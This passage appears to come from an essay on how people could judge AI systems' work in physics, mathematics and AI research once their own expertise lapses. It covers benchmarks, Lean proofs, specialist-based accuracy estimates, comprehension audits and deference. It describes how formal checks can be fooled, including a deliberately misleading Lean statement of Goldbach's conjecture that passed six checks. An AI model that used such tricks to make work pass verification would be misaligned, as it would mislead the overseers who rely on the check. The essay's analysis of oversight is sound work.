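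Sanders came to LIGO from high-energy physics and later managed the project to build the Thirty Meter Telescope. A LIGO leader told CERN Courier that Sanders had studied under the particle physicist Sam Ting and gained a lot of good project experience at Los Alamos. This background didn't teach him how to hang LIGO's mirrors, but someone who has helped to build one large experiment has seen how technical arguments get settled and what happens when a group keeps improving a design instead of building it.

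Collins and Sanders say a manager also needs interactional expertise in the new field, which he gets by talking with its scientists. Despite all his experience, Sanders needed Collins to correct him about the noise in the Japanese detector.

Referred expertise could still soften the effect of a lapse in interactional expertise. If AI took over physics but people went on building bridges and treating patients, some of them would know from their own work what an overconfident plan looks like, and could ask an AI physicist useful questions. They would do this less well than Sanders because they would have no human physicists to learn the language from. If AI overtook every field, people would have no experience from other fields to apply.

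### Scores and track records

A person with no experience of a field can still see from a test score that an AI's work in it is impressive. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3.

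But physicists had to write the answer key, and some of it was wrong. They first marked several of the model's answers as mistakes, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. If nobody had been able to recheck the working, the model's score would have been too low. A wrong answer key could just as easily make a score too high, if the model made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

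A good score on one set of tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on another. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. The farmer's records are useful because next week's forecasts will be much like last week's. But to decide whether a new physics problem is like the ones in a test, someone has to know what makes physics problems alike, and that knowledge is typical of interactional expertise.

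Track records also work badly for rare disasters. People would need to see about 3,000 uses without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This is easy for a system that reads X-rays, provided that someone eventually finds out what the patients had, but impossible for one that designs a new kind of reactor every ten years.

An outsider can compare AI systems with each other without waiting for results. Suppose two systems each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 per cent of the questions, and when they agree they will be wrong only about one time in 80. But if they make exactly the same mistakes, they will never disagree and will be wrong one time in ten. An outsider who sees two systems agree on everything can't tell whether both are excellent or both learned the same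 errors. To find out, somebody needs questions whose answers people already know.

### What Lean settled about local smoothing

Mathematics has a better substitute for expert judgement than any of these. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step, which is supposed to remove the need for expertise and persuasion, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages, which is a lot for anyone to check. A computer had verified it by 10 November 2026.

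OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how far such a check can go. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It concerns waves, which can focus very sharply at a point but, he suspected, only for a moment. Let *f* be the initial shape of a wave in *n*-dimensional space and *u*(*t*) its shape at a later time *t*, with the wave starting from rest. Mathematicians already knew that, at any single time between 1 and 2,

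‖*u*(*t*)‖ₚ ≤ *C*‖*f*‖ₚ,ₛ, where *s* = (*n* − 1)(1/2 − 1/*p*).

The left side measures the size of the wave, giving more weight to sharp peaks as *p* grows. The right side measures the size and roughness of *f*, counting up to *s* derivatives. Sogge conjectured that roughness matters less when one averages over all times between 1 and 2. For *p* ≥ 2*n*/(*n* − 1), any *s* greater than (*n* − 1)(1/2 − 1/*p*) − 1/*p* should be enough.

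In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 杨 (2026) reports that OpenAI had a proof of a conjecture in every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians had settled only the two-dimensional case, in 2019. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. The result also implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

Lean verified that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and from Lean's axioms. People can accept this without trusting OpenAI or knowing any harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics the conjecture belongs to. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is Sogge's conjecture. If the formal statement had said only that some saving in *s* is possible, instead of every saving smaller than 1/*p*, Lean would still have accepted a proof of it. Mathematicians have known versions of that much weaker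 result since the 1990s. There is no sign of such a mistake here, but a person has to read the statement to rule it out.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some statements are also very long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest definitions.

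Someone could exploit this deliberately. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis, an independent researcher, wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used a difference of this kind in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six checks he ran. Anyone who tried the number 20 would have seen the trick, but they would have had to think of trying it.

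The proof that people read may also differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that faithful translation into formal language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a careful reader comparing one theorem with its formal version.

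The same gap appears in OpenAI's six papers from December 2026 on exotic four-spheres, spaces that have the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the main paper and the Lean proof use different methods, and Lean checked only that at least one such space exists, not the papers' claim that there are infinitely many. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true could therefore spend months on an argument that Lean hasn't verified.

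Lean also can't be used to judge whether a result matters. Analysts knew that local smoothing mattered because they had spent 35 years working out what would follow from it. On the same day, OpenAI announced that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. OpenAI asked three specialists, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, to lead the work of understanding the result. For a third result, in physics, it turned to a group of eminent physicists.

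Formal proof therefore removes the need for interactional expertise in checking proofs, which is the largest part of the job, but people still need it to read a theorem's statement and to judge its importance. Reading the statement takes much less knowledge than following the proof, and a mathematician from a neighbouring area could often do it. Judging importance takes more knowledge, especially if AI systems start to choose their own problems, because there may then be no decades of human discussion to consult.

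### Specialists who can only say no

Most fields have nothing like Lean, but their specialists may be able to rule out an answer even when they can't find the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

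Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer in that field is correct. If the specialist says no, they record whether the AI system chose a different answer. A system that is right always passes this test, because the specialist has rejected a wrong answer. A system that is wrong has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and passes unless the specialist happened to reject that one. If *A* is the system's true accuracy, the share of tests it passes is

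*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1).

Solving for *A* gives the estimate:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose an AI system makes 800 diagnoses, with four possible answers each. The randomly chosen specialists will confirm their own answer about 200 times and reject it about 600 times. If the system avoids the rejected answer in 540 of those 600 cases, *q* is 0.9. By the formula, the system's accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 per cent, not 90 per cent.

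Rejections carry less information than correct answers. At 70 per cent accuracy, about 386 rejections give as precise an estimate as 100 correct answers. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right only 20 per cent of the time, matching that precision takes 7,100 rejections. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the rejections with the confirmations, which reduces the standard error in the example to about 2.4 percentage points.

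They tried the method on existing tests, deriving the specialists' judgements from the answer keys instead of asking specialists. On medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimate of 68.8 per cent, close to the 70.4 per cent from ordinary answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, rejections alone gave 10.8 per cent and ordinary answers gave 19.4 per cent, and the estimate from rejections varied widely between runs.

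Real specialists would make mistakes that an answer key doesn't. If 5 per cent of the rejections in the example were of the correct answer, the estimate would fall from 70 to 61 per cent. This is the problem of judging upwards, because a system that knows more than the cardiologist loses marks whenever it is right and she is wrong. As the system improves, her errors account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

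The method also needs cardiologists. It lets people with narrow expertise assess a system that none of them could assess alone, so each person could understand much less of the field but would still need to understand some of it. Somebody must also know the field well enough to list the possible answers, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some open-ended problems have no such list.

### Choosing what to work on

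Judging research proposals is a good example of a problem without a list of answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had confident and clearly different views.

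The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at carrying out tasks on their own, but they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

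The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models could form a considered opinion. Before discussion, two researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Discussing their judgements and dropping the ones they felt less sure of raised this to 68 per cent. Some disagreements were substantive, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Collins would expect conversation between practitioners to improve their judgement in this way, though it could also lead them to agree on something false.

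That possibility matters because TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred research succeeds, so a model with better judgement than any researcher might score badly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. A model receives a fixed research problem, designs a series of experiments, and draws conclusions, while a second AI system does the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

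The two findings are compatible. TasteVal tests how well a model investigates a problem that somebody has already chosen, and TASTE tests the choice of problem. An outsider can read TasteVal's scores without knowing anything about AI research, because Sherburn picked eight tasks that represent it and decided what counts as doing well. No score will be available in time to help people decide which problem deserves ten years of work, so they have to rely on someone's sense of the field. For now, step 5 looks strongest for this kind of judgement.

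### Asking people to explain

If some judgements still need people who understand the work, a company could check that it has such people. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed this for companies that use AI to develop AI. They worry that AI systems produce so much code that people will stop reading it long before it becomes too difficult for them. They quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

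In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it, then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the process. The auditors also look for signs that the team understood the work when they approved it. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has corrected the failure. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything.

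Auditors don't need to examine everything. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, they need to audit 90 for the same chance.

The audit resembles an imitation game, since experts question people to find out whether they understand a field. Both the auditors and the people they question need interactional expertise for it to work. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the technical qualifications of subject experts and don't allow auditors to leave the judgement to AI. If people no longer understood the field, no team could pass the audit and nobody could conduct it.

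An audit is therefore no substitute for interactional expertise, but it might help preserve it. If an audit could halt a release, firms would have a reason to train human checkers. However, the proposal doesn't require anyone to explain a model's behaviour beyond the industry's prevailing level of understanding. If that level fell, the standard for this part of the audit would fall too.

### Deferring without understanding

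The most radical reply to step 5 is that people may not need to judge AI systems' work at all, because they could simply believe what a reliable system tells them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the argument for this from track records. If a system is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers without mixing in your own opinion.

Suppose a doctor is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI system about 95 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 per cent of questions, and the system will be right in 89 per cent of those disagreements. A doctor who always trusts her own view when they disagree loses most of the system's benefit. She can improve on the system only if she can recognise the other 11 per cent of disagreements, in which she is right.

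Some mathematicians find this kind of belief unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has checked, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't count himself as knowing them until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. He recalls explaining a problem to a famous mathematician who saw within one conversation which assumptions it needed, when Friedman and his supervisor had taken months. A certificate doesn't give anyone that ability. Friedman objects to the loss of understanding, but he still believes the results, and he seems right to, because deference can be rational without understanding.

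Lange also rejects complete deference, for different reasons. An AI system may overlook something the user knows, its success may make it look infallible, and a user who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. He proposes that people should defer by default but hold back in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
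- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

People can sometimes recognise these situations without any special knowledge. A patient knows that she forgot to mention a medicine, and anyone can see that two systems have given different answers. Other cases are harder to recognise. Someone who had only read about the noise in the Japanese detector would have had no reason to doubt an AI system that attributed it to scattered light, but Collins's host in Tokyo would have known not to believe it.

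A person who could recognise none of the four situations would have to defer every time. Most people already defer to their doctors in much this way, and it usually serves them well. But a patient who can't judge her doctor benefits from other doctors who can, and who may object, refuse a referral or report him. After a lapse, only other AI systems could do this for her. They might do it better than doctors, provided they don't share the mistakes of the system they're judging and their developers have no reason to keep quiet about what they find.
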